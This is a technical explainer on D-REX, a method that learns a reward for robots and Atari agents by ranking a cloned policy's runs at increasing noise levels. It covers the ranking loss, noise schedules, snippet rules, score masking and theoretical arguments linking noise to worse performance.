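# Ranking demonstrations automatically by adding noise to a cloned policy

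## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX) is a method for teaching a robot or a game-playing program a task from recordings of someone attempting it, possibly badly. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced it as a way to do the task better than the recordings do. D-REX builds on trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), which mostly the same people had published earlier that year. In T-REX, a person sorts the recordings from worst to best, and a neural network learns to score behavior so that the scores reproduce that order. D-REX does not need a person to sort the recordings.

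### A robot that should run forward

In one example task, a simulated robot with legs has to run forward as fast as it can without falling over. At every step, the simulation is in some *state*, here the positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints, and the robot takes an *action*, here a set of motor torques. A *policy* assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. Running a policy once produces a *trajectory*, or rollout, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Trajectories in tasks like this are typically 1,000 steps long. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory from someone attempting the task.

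A *reward function* gives each state a number. For the running robot, the number could be the distance in meters it covers in that step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so a run that covers 40 meters has a return of 40. Formal definitions usually multiply the reward at step *t* by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's performance is its expected return, the average over many runs.

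*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by running it and shifting it toward actions that led to higher returns, so it needs a reward function. Such a function is easy to write for running forward but not for most household chores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and point out that a simple hand-written reward often produces behavior that scores well without doing what people wanted. Researchers who study reward learning therefore mostly test on tasks that already have a reward. They hide this *true reward*, the benchmark's own score, from the learner and use it only to evaluate the result.

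### Why imitation stops at the demonstrator's level

When nobody can write down a reward for a task, someone can still demonstrate it. The simplest way to use a demonstration is *behavioral cloning*, which fits a policy, called the *clone*, to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action. This loss is 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9, so training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions.

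This loss doesn't depend on whether an action was good, so if the demonstrator drags the robot's left leg, the best-fitting clone drags it too. A clone can also fit the data closely and still fail when it controls the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, points out that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets. For example, a clone trained only on upright running has no examples of recovering from a stumble.

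In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues expect a clone to do about as well as the average demonstration, or slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread about evenly at random. If the demonstrator in the example pushes off correctly eight times out of ten and errs in a different way each of the other two times, a clone that always takes the most probable action pushes off correctly every time. But the clone still drags its leg, because the demonstrator does so in every stride. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance "ceiling" that holds as long as the learner has no reward or other correcting signal. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the agent is by design not generally meant to outperform its expert.

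There are exceptions, but their improvement comes from a source other than the demonstrations. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) reports scores above the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots. Its method adds one bonus for trying state–action pairs the learner is uncertain about and another for exploring states away from the demonstrated path.

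### What a comparison adds

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward function behind the demonstrations, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then optimize. In principle, this lets the learner outperform the demonstrator. For example, someone who runs badly may still be trying to run fast, and a program that inferred this goal could learn to run faster than they do.

Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal, which can keep the learned policy from outperforming the demonstrator. If the robot in the demonstration jogs at 1 meter per second, a reward that peaks at exactly that speed fits perfectly, and optimizing it yields a robot that jogs at the same speed. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since every behavior is equally optimal under it. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse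 Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the T-REX paper, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) describe the usual approach as seeking a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations, while theirs seeks one that *explains* the ranking of the demonstrations.

Suppose there are three demonstrations, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 meters per second, and someone ranks the faster above the slower each time. This rules out the all-zero reward, which gives all three the same return, and a reward that peaks at 1 meter per second. A reward that rises with speed fits the ranking, and it scores a run at 3 meters per second above all three, so reinforcement learning with this reward would favor running faster than the demonstrations. But a reward that rises up to 1.5 meters per second and then drops fits the ranking equally well. Whether a learned reward keeps rising past the best demonstration depends on how the network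 generalizes, which has to be tested by experiment.

A ranking also carries information about behavior that an expert never shows. The D-REX paper proves this with a small problem in which one action is best, a second is worse and a third is far worse still. For the robot, these could be running, standing still and crashing to the ground. An expert demonstrates only running, so inverse reinforcement learning can settle on a reward of 1 for running and 0 for the other two, which makes the expert optimal but treats standing and crashing as equally bad. This does no harm while the robot can run, but on ice, where it cannot, the learned reward gives no reason to prefer standing to crashing. Ranking the three trajectories forces the reward to give each a different value.

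The same paper makes the point more generally for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as forward speed and torso height. Each comparison is then an inequality requiring the weights to give the better trajectory a higher total. Knowing only the best policy gives one inequality between that policy and each of the others. A complete ranking adds the inequalities among the others, so the set of weights that fit can only shrink or stay the same. The theorem assumes a ranking of every possible policy, which nobody has, and it guarantees only that the ranking doesn't make the reward more ambiguous. The same is true of adding any correct comparison.

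### The pairwise ranking loss

T-REX takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and requires only their states, not their actions. A neural network assigns a learned reward to each state, and the learned return of a trajectory τ, written Ĵ(τ), is the sum of these rewards over its states. Training adjusts the network so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher learned returns.

The link between returns and rankings comes from the Luce–Shepard choice rule, a model of how people choose. In the simplified form that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its utility. T-REX puts the exponential of the learned return in the place of the utility, so the probability that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

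$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat J(A)}}{e^{\hat J(A)} + e^{\hat J(B)}}$$

When the ranking places A above B, the pair's loss is −log P(A ≻ B), and training minimizes the total loss over the ranked pairs. Christiano and colleagues already used the same rule for short video clips. They compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

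Suppose the network gives A a return of 5 and B a return of 3. Then e⁵ is about 148.4 and e³ about 20.1, so P(A ≻ B) = 148.4 / 168.5, or about 0.88. The loss, using the natural logarithm, is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the network ranked them wrongly, giving A 3 and B 5, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13.

| Learned return of A minus that of B | Probability that A is preferred | Loss when the ranking puts A first |
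|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The correction that training applies to a pair is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives to the correct order. For a gap of 2 between the predicted returns, this factor is 0.12 if the pair is in the right order and 0.88 if it is in the wrong order. Training therefore mostly corrects the pairs that the network still gets wrong. The all-zero reward has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so a network that orders most pairs correctly by a modest margin can have a lower loss.

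The formula depends only on the gap between the two returns, so returns of 105 and 103 give the same probability of 0.88, and the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary. The rankings don't determine the scale either. Doubling every reward widens the gap from 2 to 4 and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 without changing the order of the returns. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained five networks separately, divided each one's output by its standard deviation and used the average as the reward for reinforcement learning.

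A dozen demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so T-REX trains on short clips. It picks two demonstrations at random, takes 50 consecutive steps from each, and gives the pair of clips the same label as the pair of full runs. For the robots, this produced 5,000 training pairs. Some of the labels are bound to be wrong, since a smooth clip from a bad run can be paired with a stumble from a good one, but the loss tolerates a share of wrong labels. Learning the reward from these pairs is ordinary two-way classification, so unlike many older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, T-REX does not have to solve a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly while it searches for the reward.

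### Who does the ranking

T-REX relies on a person to rank the demonstrations. Comparing is often easier than scoring, as Christiano and colleagues found in some of their tasks, but it still takes time. Their contractors spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task, judging several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips at 3 to 5 seconds a pair. T-REX uses only 66 pairs, but each pair consists of two whole demonstrations.

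People also get the order wrong. For the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari game recordings and a short description of the goal to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They collected six answers per pair, kept the most common one, and discarded ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. The share of remaining pairs in the correct order ranged from 58.6% in the racing game Enduro to 88.1% in Breakout. Guessing would give 50% in any game. Brown and colleagues regard these figures as a worst case, since the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random.

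People compare two trajectories less reliably when the trajectories are close in quality. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), people picked the better of two clips, for instance the simulated cheetah that runs faster, and their choices agreed less with the true reward as the difference in return shrank. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people judged clips of a simulated walker. When an existing method chose the pairs, people could give a clear answer for only 53% of them, and about 67% of their answers matched the true reward. That method picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. *S-EPOA* argues that such pairs tend to have similar returns, so the comparisons chosen as most useful for learning the reward are also the hardest for people to judge. Participants in a study for *FARPLS* (2024), a tool for labeling robot trajectories, also had trouble with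 similar pairs until they had settled on consistent criteria.

This matters particularly for learning from demonstrations, because one competent person's attempts at a task are often about equally good, and a single demonstration can't be ranked.

Old recordings can be hard to rank because the people who made them may no longer be around to say which attempts went well, and a stranger has to guess at the goal. There can also be too many of them. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2025) describes collections of human gameplay, from test sessions and released games, that are too large to label by hand. Ranking a small subset may be enough, since the T-REX loss worked about as well with 5% of the trajectories ranked as with all of them. But *TROFI* sorted the trajectories by the benchmark's own rewards in place of human judgments, so the result does not show that people could have ranked them.

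D-REX gets its ranking by deliberately producing worse behavior. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator's running, runs it once as is, then runs it again with random actions mixed in so that the robot staggers or falls. The first run can be ranked higher without anyone watching either one, provided that the random actions do make the robot run worse.

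## Turning noise levels into a ranking

D-REX first trains a clone on a set of unranked demonstrations. It then runs the clone K times at each noise level in a preset list, called the *noise schedule*. For any two runs at different levels, it labels the less noisy run as the better one. As in T-REX, it then trains a reward network on these labels with the pairwise ranking loss, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the learned reward.

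D-REX uses the clone only to produce runs of graded quality, and the final policy is a separate one. D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions as well as the states, because the clone learns to predict those actions, whereas T-REX can learn from recordings that show only states. Brown and colleagues suggest that a method for imitating from states alone could remove this requirement, but they did not try it.

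### Adding noise to the clone

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on Atari games. Each robot's policy was cloned from one demonstration of 1,000 steps. Because a robot's action is a set of continuous torques, the loss was the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated torques. Training ran for 10,000 updates on batches of 128 steps, or about 1,280 passes over the demonstration, with a penalty on large network weights to limit memorizing. The Atari clones learned from ten demonstrations per game. Brown and colleagues held out a fifth of the recorded Atari steps and stopped training when the error on them had not improved for six checks in a row.

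The noise enters one step at a time. For a robot with n motors, the noisy policy is

$$\pi_{BC}(s_t \mid \varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \pi_{BC}(s_t) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ a_t \sim \mathcal{U}([-1,1]^n) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The first line is the clone's own action. The second is a random action, with each motor's torque drawn uniformly from its full range, scaled to run from −1 to 1. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has six motors. At ε = 0.1, all six torques are random in about 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. These steps are scattered through the run, so the clone has to carry on from whatever posture the last random action left the robot in.

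Atari games have a short list of possible actions, such as moving left or firing. If |A| is the number of actions, the noisy policy gives them these probabilities:

$$\pi_{BC}(a_t \mid s_t, \varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the clone's action} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The clone's action gets an extra ε/|A| because a random draw sometimes lands on it. In a game with four actions, the levels Brown and colleagues used for Atari work out as follows.

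| Noise level ε | Probability of the clone's action | Probability of each other action | Expected departures from the clone in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | 18.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 56.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75 |

At ε = 1 the clone has no influence, and the policy picks actions uniformly at random. The lowest noise level is slightly above zero because a clone with no randomness can get stuck in some games.

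### Counting the ranked pairs

The robot experiments used 20 noise levels, spaced evenly from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each level, for 100 runs in total. Runs at the same level count as equally good, so only pairs from different levels receive a label. The 20 levels form 190 pairs, and each pair of levels gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of runs. This makes 4,750 labeled pairs, compared with 66 for T-REX.

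These labels are less reliable when the two noise levels are close. A run at ε = 0.50 that lasts the full 1,000 steps has about 500 random actions, and one at ε = 0.45 has about 450. The noisier run will almost always contain more random actions, but it need not be the worse run, because a single badly timed torque can tip the robot over while dozens of others do little harm. Brown and colleagues therefore discarded every pair of noisy runs whose levels were less than 0.3 apart, which they report made reward learning more stable. With levels 0.05 apart, the minimum gap is six levels, which leaves 105 of the 190 combinations of levels and 2,625 of the 4,750 pairs of runs.

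The filter discards almost half the pairs, but T-REX's experiments suggest this is worthwhile. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbors in a correctly sorted list of demonstrations before training. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Dropping the closest pairs helps keep the share of wrong labels low.

The Atari schedule had only five noise levels, with 20 runs at each. Those levels form ten pairs, and each pair of levels gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of runs, for a total of 4,000. Brown and colleagues don't mention requiring a minimum gap between noise levels for the Atari games, where neighboring levels are already 0.23 or 0.25 apart.

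D-REX differs from earlier uses of noise in inverse reinforcement learning in using several noise levels. Brown and colleagues point to two earlier methods that compare the demonstrations with random or slightly perturbed trajectories and look for a reward under which the demonstrations do better. They regard both as special cases of D-REX, with one noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. From one level, a network can learn that the demonstrator's running is better than flailing, but it gets no information about whether a slight stagger is better than a severe one. A reward has to get such differences right for reinforcement learning to improve a policy by following it.

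Producing the runs takes little compute in simulation, since the robots' 100 runs total at most 100,000 steps, a tenth of the 1 million that reinforcement learning then used with the learned reward. Producing them on a physical robot would be harder, because in most of the runs the robot takes random actions at least a quarter of the time.

### From runs to training examples

As in T-REX, the reward network trains on short snippets of the runs. For the robots, the snippets were at most 50 steps long, with no minimum length. For Atari, they were 50 to 200 frames long, and D-REX drew 40,000 pairs of them, an average of ten for every pair of runs. The Atari network received only every fourth observation, which sped up training without losing motion information, since each observation contains four successive frames.

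Each snippet gets the label of the run it comes from, which causes a problem in games that change as they go on. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. If the opening of a good run, with a full wall, is paired with a later part of a bad run, with a few bricks missing, the network wrongly learns from the label that a full wall is better than a damaged one.

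To prevent this, Brown and colleagues required the snippet from the less noisy run to start at least as late in its game as the snippet from the noisier run did. The rule comes from T-REX, where Brown and colleagues found that it worked better than pairing snippets at random. They think this is likely because it rules out comparisons between a late part of a worse run and an early part of a better one, and because it pushes the network toward rewards that rise as the game progresses. In the Breakout example, the snippet from the better run now usually has fewer bricks left, both because the play was better and because more time has passed. The extra time has nothing to do with skill, so the rule also builds in a preference for whatever tends to happen later in a game.

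Brown and colleagues describe this rule only for the games. For the robots they used an *ensemble*, averaging several reward networks as T-REX also did. They drew three different sets of 5,000 snippet pairs and trained one network on each. This is meant to prevent overfitting, where a network fits accidents of its training data. Networks trained on different pairs are unlikely to fit the same accidents, so averaging reduces their effect. Overfitting matters more here than in ordinary prediction because reinforcement learning searches for the states that score highest. If one network gave a huge reward for a robot lying on its back, a policy could learn to lie on its back.

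Before averaging the networks' outputs, Brown and colleagues subtracted each network's running average from its output and divided by its running standard deviation, so that no network dominated the average just because its outputs were larger.

### Masking, squashing and doing nothing

Atari games display their score on the screen, which is the reward network's only input. The network could match the ranking by using the score, or a cruder cue such as its number of digits, without learning which play leads to a high score. Brown and colleagues, who give the digit example, therefore blanked out the score and the number of lives left, and D-REX does the same. In some games they covered more of the screen. Enduro shows the car's position in the race on its dashboard, so they covered the bottom half of the dashboard. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they covered the count of rescued divers and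 the oxygen meter.

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), before using it for reinforcement learning. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a raw reward of −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.98. This was meant to keep rewards on a scale that the learning algorithm could handle. They used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps.

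Squashing has two side effects. One is that it can change which behavior is best. Suppose one policy earns raw rewards of 10 and then 0, and another earns 4 and then 4. The first has the higher raw total, 10 against 8. After squashing, the first gets about 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 and the second 0.98 + 0.98 = 1.96. The ranking loss shapes the raw totals, but PPO maximizes the squashed ones, so the two may favor different policies.

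The other side effect is that every squashed reward is positive, so a policy earns reward for each step it survives. In most Atari games, policies that survive longer tend to score higher, so the learned reward might be little more than a bonus for staying alive. Brown and colleagues tested this by training policies on a constant reward of 1 per step. Those policies did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

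The same problem was more extreme in some games that wait at the start screen until the player acts. A policy trained on the learned reward would sometimes stay there, collecting a small reward at every step almost without end. The noisy runs do little to discourage this, because even a fully random policy soon presses a button that starts the game.

To address this, they added four 500-step trajectories to each game, in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Pairing each of the four with all 100 noisy runs gives up to 400 more comparisons, all of which lower the reward for an idle screen. Brown and colleagues concede that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, but argue that doing nothing is commonly worse than trying. They set aside very risky tasks, where doing nothing might be best.

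### What people still supply

D-REX needs no human labels in the sense that no one ranks the noisy runs. But a person did decide to rank the four do-nothing trajectories at the bottom, for a reason unrelated to noise levels. This step takes little effort, and it would be wrong for a task such as guarding a door, which mostly involves standing still.

The rule on where snippets start relies on a similar but weaker assumption, that later stages of a game are normally better. This fits games where the player clears bricks or shoots down waves of enemies, but it would fit a balancing task less well, because a robot that balances perfectly looks the same at the end as at the beginning.

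Masking is different because it withholds information from the learner, although a person who knows the game has to find the score on the screen. Its main purpose is to make the benchmark a fair test, and a household robot with no scoreboard in view would not need it.

The robot experiments used none of these three devices. Brown and colleagues ranked by noise level alone, except for the original demonstration, which they also put in the pool from which they drew pairs. Its place at the top of the ranking follows from the idea that the clone does worse with added noise. People still had to choose the noise schedule, the gap of 0.3 and the form of the noise.

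On the *D-REX Project Page*, Brown and colleagues call the method modular. Another imitation method could replace behavioral cloning, another way of degrading the policy could replace random actions, and any method that learns from preferences could replace T-REX. The method would still need an adjustable way to make behavior reliably worse.

### Noise while recording demonstrations

Before D-REX, robotics researchers had added noise to behavior for a nearly opposite purpose, to improve the clone. A clone's small errors lead it into states that the demonstrations do not cover, such as a stumble, where it makes larger errors.

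*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the control signal while a person or a program controls the robot, so the demonstrator has to keep correcting the robot's course. The recordings then contain the corrections, and the clone learns them along with the rest of the task.

The noise should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make, which nobody knows before training it. DART therefore works in rounds. After each round of demonstrations it trains a clone and compares the clone's action with the demonstrator's action in every recorded state. From these differences it computes the noise for the next round, which has a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ:

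$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} (\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t))(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t))^\top\right], \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

Here π̂ is the clone, π* is the demonstrator, T is the number of steps and x_t is the state at step t. The trace, tr, adds up the variances of the individual motors. The number α is a guess at the total squared error the finished robot will make over a run.

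Suppose a robot has two motors, and the clone's average squared error is 0.09 at the knee and 0.01 at the ankle, for a total of 0.10. Over 100 steps, noise of this size would produce a total squared deviation of 10. If the guess α is 20, DART doubles both variances, to 0.18 and 0.02. The knee still gets nine times as much variance as the ankle because the clone's error is larger at the knee.

In tests where four people taught a physical robot to grasp objects in clutter, Laskey and colleagues found that DART performed 62% better on average than plain behavioral cloning. They also proved that the noise reduces an upper bound on the drift whenever the robot makes some errors, assuming the noise doesn't change how the demonstrator acts. But people may well act differently when noise disturbs the controls. If the clone can already match the demonstrator perfectly, the noise brings no benefit.

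A later theoretical analysis suggests that the tuning in rounds may be unnecessary. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study robots that become unstable without constant correction. On some of these systems, any algorithm that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. They prove that one round of data collection is enough, with noise of a fixed size in half of the runs. If the system is smooth and the expert can recover from limited disturbances, the error over a whole run then grows at most in proportion to its length.

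In their recipe, the robot carries out the noisy action, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the clone never learns to imitate the noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained clones of HalfCheetah on the noisy actions instead, the clones performed very badly. It also matters that half of the runs have no noise. Noise pushes the robot off its normal path, and a clone trained only on noisy runs keeps an error that depends on the size of the noise, however well it fits its data.

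D-REX adds noise to the clone after the demonstrator has finished, and uses the resulting runs as examples of what to avoid. The reward network doesn't take actions as input, so there is no need to choose which action to record. Laskey and colleagues aim for small disturbances that the demonstrator can correct. On Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot, their noise lowered the demonstrator's return by only 5% during data collection. But D-REX needs runs that go badly wrong, because runs that are all about equally good would be as hard to rank as the original demonstrations.

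A user could combine the two, since D-REX can start from any imitation policy, but the demonstrator must still be available for the demonstrations to be disturbed. The combination might also need a different noise schedule. A clone that has learned to recover from disturbances should lose less from a few random actions, so its runs at the lowest noise levels may be too similar in quality to rank by noise level.

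## Why more noise should mean worse behavior

D-REX labels the less noisy of two runs as the better one without checking how well either performed. In an appendix to the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues justify this by showing that a clone takes more wrong actions as noise increases, and they conclude that its performance falls. The number of wrong actions does rise for almost any useful clone, but the conclusion about performance is less certain because some wrong actions do far more harm than others. A policy that is worse on average can also still produce the better of two runs.

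### Counting wrong actions

The argument uses a simplified task with T steps and |A| possible actions. Each state has exactly one best action, and every other action counts as a mistake. A mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at any other step.

A policy that always picks the best action makes mistakes only because of the noise. With probability ε, a random action replaces the policy's choice, and the random action is wrong with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. With four actions and ε = 0.2, the chance of a mistake at each step is 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15.

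A clone of an imperfect demonstrator also makes mistakes of its own. Let β be the probability that the clone picks the best action, which Brown and colleagues take to be the same in every state. The clone acts for itself with probability 1 − ε, and is then wrong with probability 1 − β. Adding the mistakes from random actions gives the total probability of a mistake at each step:

$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

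With many possible actions, a random one is almost always wrong, so the formula simplifies to 1 − β(1 − ε). Over 1,000 steps, a clone with β = 0.6 then makes an average of 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1.

Long runs stay close to these averages. Brown and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its mean. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that the number of mistakes is 50 or more away from its average is at most 1.4%, so a run at ε = 0.5 will practically always contain more mistakes than one without noise. But when two noise levels are only 0.05 apart, the averages differ by 30 mistakes, and the noisier run has fewer mistakes about 7% of the time.

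### The clone has to beat chance

The derivative of the mistake probability with respect to the noise level is

$$\frac{dp_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = \beta - \frac{1}{|A|}$$

Adding noise replaces some of the clone's choices with random ones. The clone picks the best action with probability β, and a random choice does so with probability 1/|A|, so mistakes increase with noise only if β is greater than 1/|A|. With four actions, the clone has to pick the best one more than 25% of the time.

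If β is only 0.2, the mistake probability falls from 0.80 without noise to 0.75 at ε = 1. Over 1,000 steps, the clone makes 800 mistakes and the random policy 750, so the noise ranking ranks the run with more mistakes higher. If β is 0.3, the clone barely beats chance, and the count rises only from 700 to 750 as ε goes from 0 to 1, so there is little difference to rank the runs by.

The simplified formula does not show this condition, since 1 − β(1 − ε) rises with ε for any β above zero. Brown and colleagues do state a similar requirement in words, that the clone should perform significantly better than a completely random policy.

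The threshold is higher when several actions are equally good. If m of the |A| actions are good, a random choice is right with probability m/|A|, and the clone has to be right more often than that. In Breakout, almost any paddle movement is fine while the ball is far away, so noise at those moments changes little.

The simulated robots don't have a finite list of actions, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. One fix is to count an action as correct if every torque is close enough to the best one. HalfCheetah has six motors, so if "close enough" covers a tenth of each motor's range, a random action is correct about once in a million steps, far less often than any clone that is sometimes close to the best action.

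The assumption that β is the same in every state is unrealistic. In Breakout, for example, a clone without randomness can get stuck because it never releases a new ball after missing one. In that state β is 0, and only a random action can restart play. A little noise is therefore better than none, even for a clone that plays well the rest of the time.

### From more mistakes to a lower return

To get from mistakes to performance, it helps to know what each mistake costs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an exact formula for this. They work with costs in place of rewards, so lower is better, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the total expected cost of a policy π and π* is the expert, then

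$$J(\pi) = J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_\pi}\left[Q_t(s,\pi) - Q_t(s,\pi^*)\right]$$

Here d^t_π is the distribution of states that the policy π reaches at step t. Q_t(s, π) is the cost of the rest of the run if π picks the action in state s and the expert takes over after that. The term in brackets is therefore the extra cost of a single action.

When the expert always picks the best action, the total reward a policy loses relative to the expert equals its expected number of mistakes times the average reward lost per mistake. If the average loss is 0.5, 400 mistakes lose 200 and 700 mistakes lose 350. If the average loss is the same at every noise level, more mistakes always mean worse performance. The order can hold even if the average varies. In this example, it reverses only if the average loss at the higher noise level drops below 200/700, or about 0.29.

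Mistakes should get worse on average as noise increases, because a clone's own mistakes, such as dragging a leg, are mostly copied from a reasonably competent demonstrator, while random actions include the worst ones available. D-REX can therefore work even when noise reduces the number of mistakes. For example, a clone that always takes the second-best of four actions has β = 0, so noise reduces its mistakes from 1,000 to 750, but its return probably still falls.

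The ranking can also be wrong when mistakes are much worse in some states than in others. Suppose a driving game has four actions, and a run spends 500 steps on open road and 500 steps near other cars. The clone picks the best action 90% of the time on open road but only 10% near other cars. A mistake lowers the reward by 0.1 on open road and by 0.5 near other cars.

| | Mistakes at ε = 0 | Cost at ε = 0 | Mistakes at ε = 1 | Cost at ε = 1 |
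|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 50 | 5 | 375 | 37.5 |
| Near other cars | 450 | 225 | 375 | 187.5 |
| Total | 500 | 230 | 750 | 225 |

On average the clone picks the best action half the time, twice as often as chance. The random policy makes 50% more mistakes but has a slightly lower total cost, because the clone does worse than chance where mistakes add the most to that total.

Average performance can still fall as noise increases when some random actions do much more harm than others, as long as the harmful mistakes become more frequent. Suppose each random action has a 1% chance of tipping the running robot over, which ends the run, and otherwise does no harm. The robot then lasts 632 steps on average at ε = 0.1, 199 steps at ε = 0.5 and 100 steps at ε = 1.

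Some direct evidence indicates that the effect of an error depends on when it happens. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and measured whether the arm drifted further from its original path. In most states, the drift changed too little or too inconsistently to classify. In the rest, the error grew more often than it shrank. Growth also varied by task. In one set of demonstrations, the median rate was 0.009 per step for moving a can and 0.017 for a more precise task called "square". At these rates, an error grows by about 24% and 50%, respectively, over the 24 steps Goyal measured.

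These results show that treating all errors as equally harmful is a poor approximation for robot arms, but they don't show that D-REX would fail on them. Goyal measured drift, not lost reward, and the errors were about as large as those a trained policy usually makes, whereas D-REX draws random torques from the full range.

### The compounding-error bound

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that treating steps as independent ignores *compounding errors*, where one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state and the clone then makes more mistakes. To cover this, they apply a result from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, to the noisy clone:

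$$J(\pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid \varepsilon)) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\,(1-\beta(1-\varepsilon))$$

The factor T² comes from a worst case. The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can make the clone fail on up to T remaining steps, each with a cost of at most 1. J has to be a cost in this formula, although it is a return in the rest of the D-REX paper. If J were a return, the formula would only put an upper limit on the noisy clone's performance, and that limit would rise with noise.

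This result shows only that an upper limit on the clone's gap from the expert grows with noise, though Brown and colleagues describe it as proof that the gap itself grows. If one policy's gap is at most 10 and another's is at most 20, the second gap can still be smaller. Proving that the noisier policy is worse would require a lower limit on its gap that is above the upper limit for the less noisy one.

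The bound is also too loose to be useful here. For 1,000 steps and β = 0.6, it allows an extra cost of 400,000 without noise, 700,000 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000,000 at ε = 1, but a run of 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000 in total. The bound only rules anything out if the policy makes a mistake less than once in 1,000 steps, which no policy with noticeable noise can do.

Ross and colleagues also give a tighter limit for tasks where the expert can recover from mistakes. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost, and p is the policy's mistake rate in the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most u × T × p. With u = 1, the limits for the example are 400, 700 and 1,000. These are possible values, but the actual extra cost could be lower.

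How much errors compound in practice varies widely. On some tasks, a clone does as badly as the T² limit allows. But in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) cloned experts on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game Beam Rider, using runs of different lengths. Once they scaled the rewards to make those runs comparable, the clone's gap from the expert did not grow with the length of the run.

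At the other extreme, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that cloning errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, as the robots' torques are. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives growth of up to 2^H over H steps, or about a millionfold over 20 steps. Both results concern the worst tasks in a class, so we can't use them to determine which of two noise levels leads to worse behavior on a particular task.

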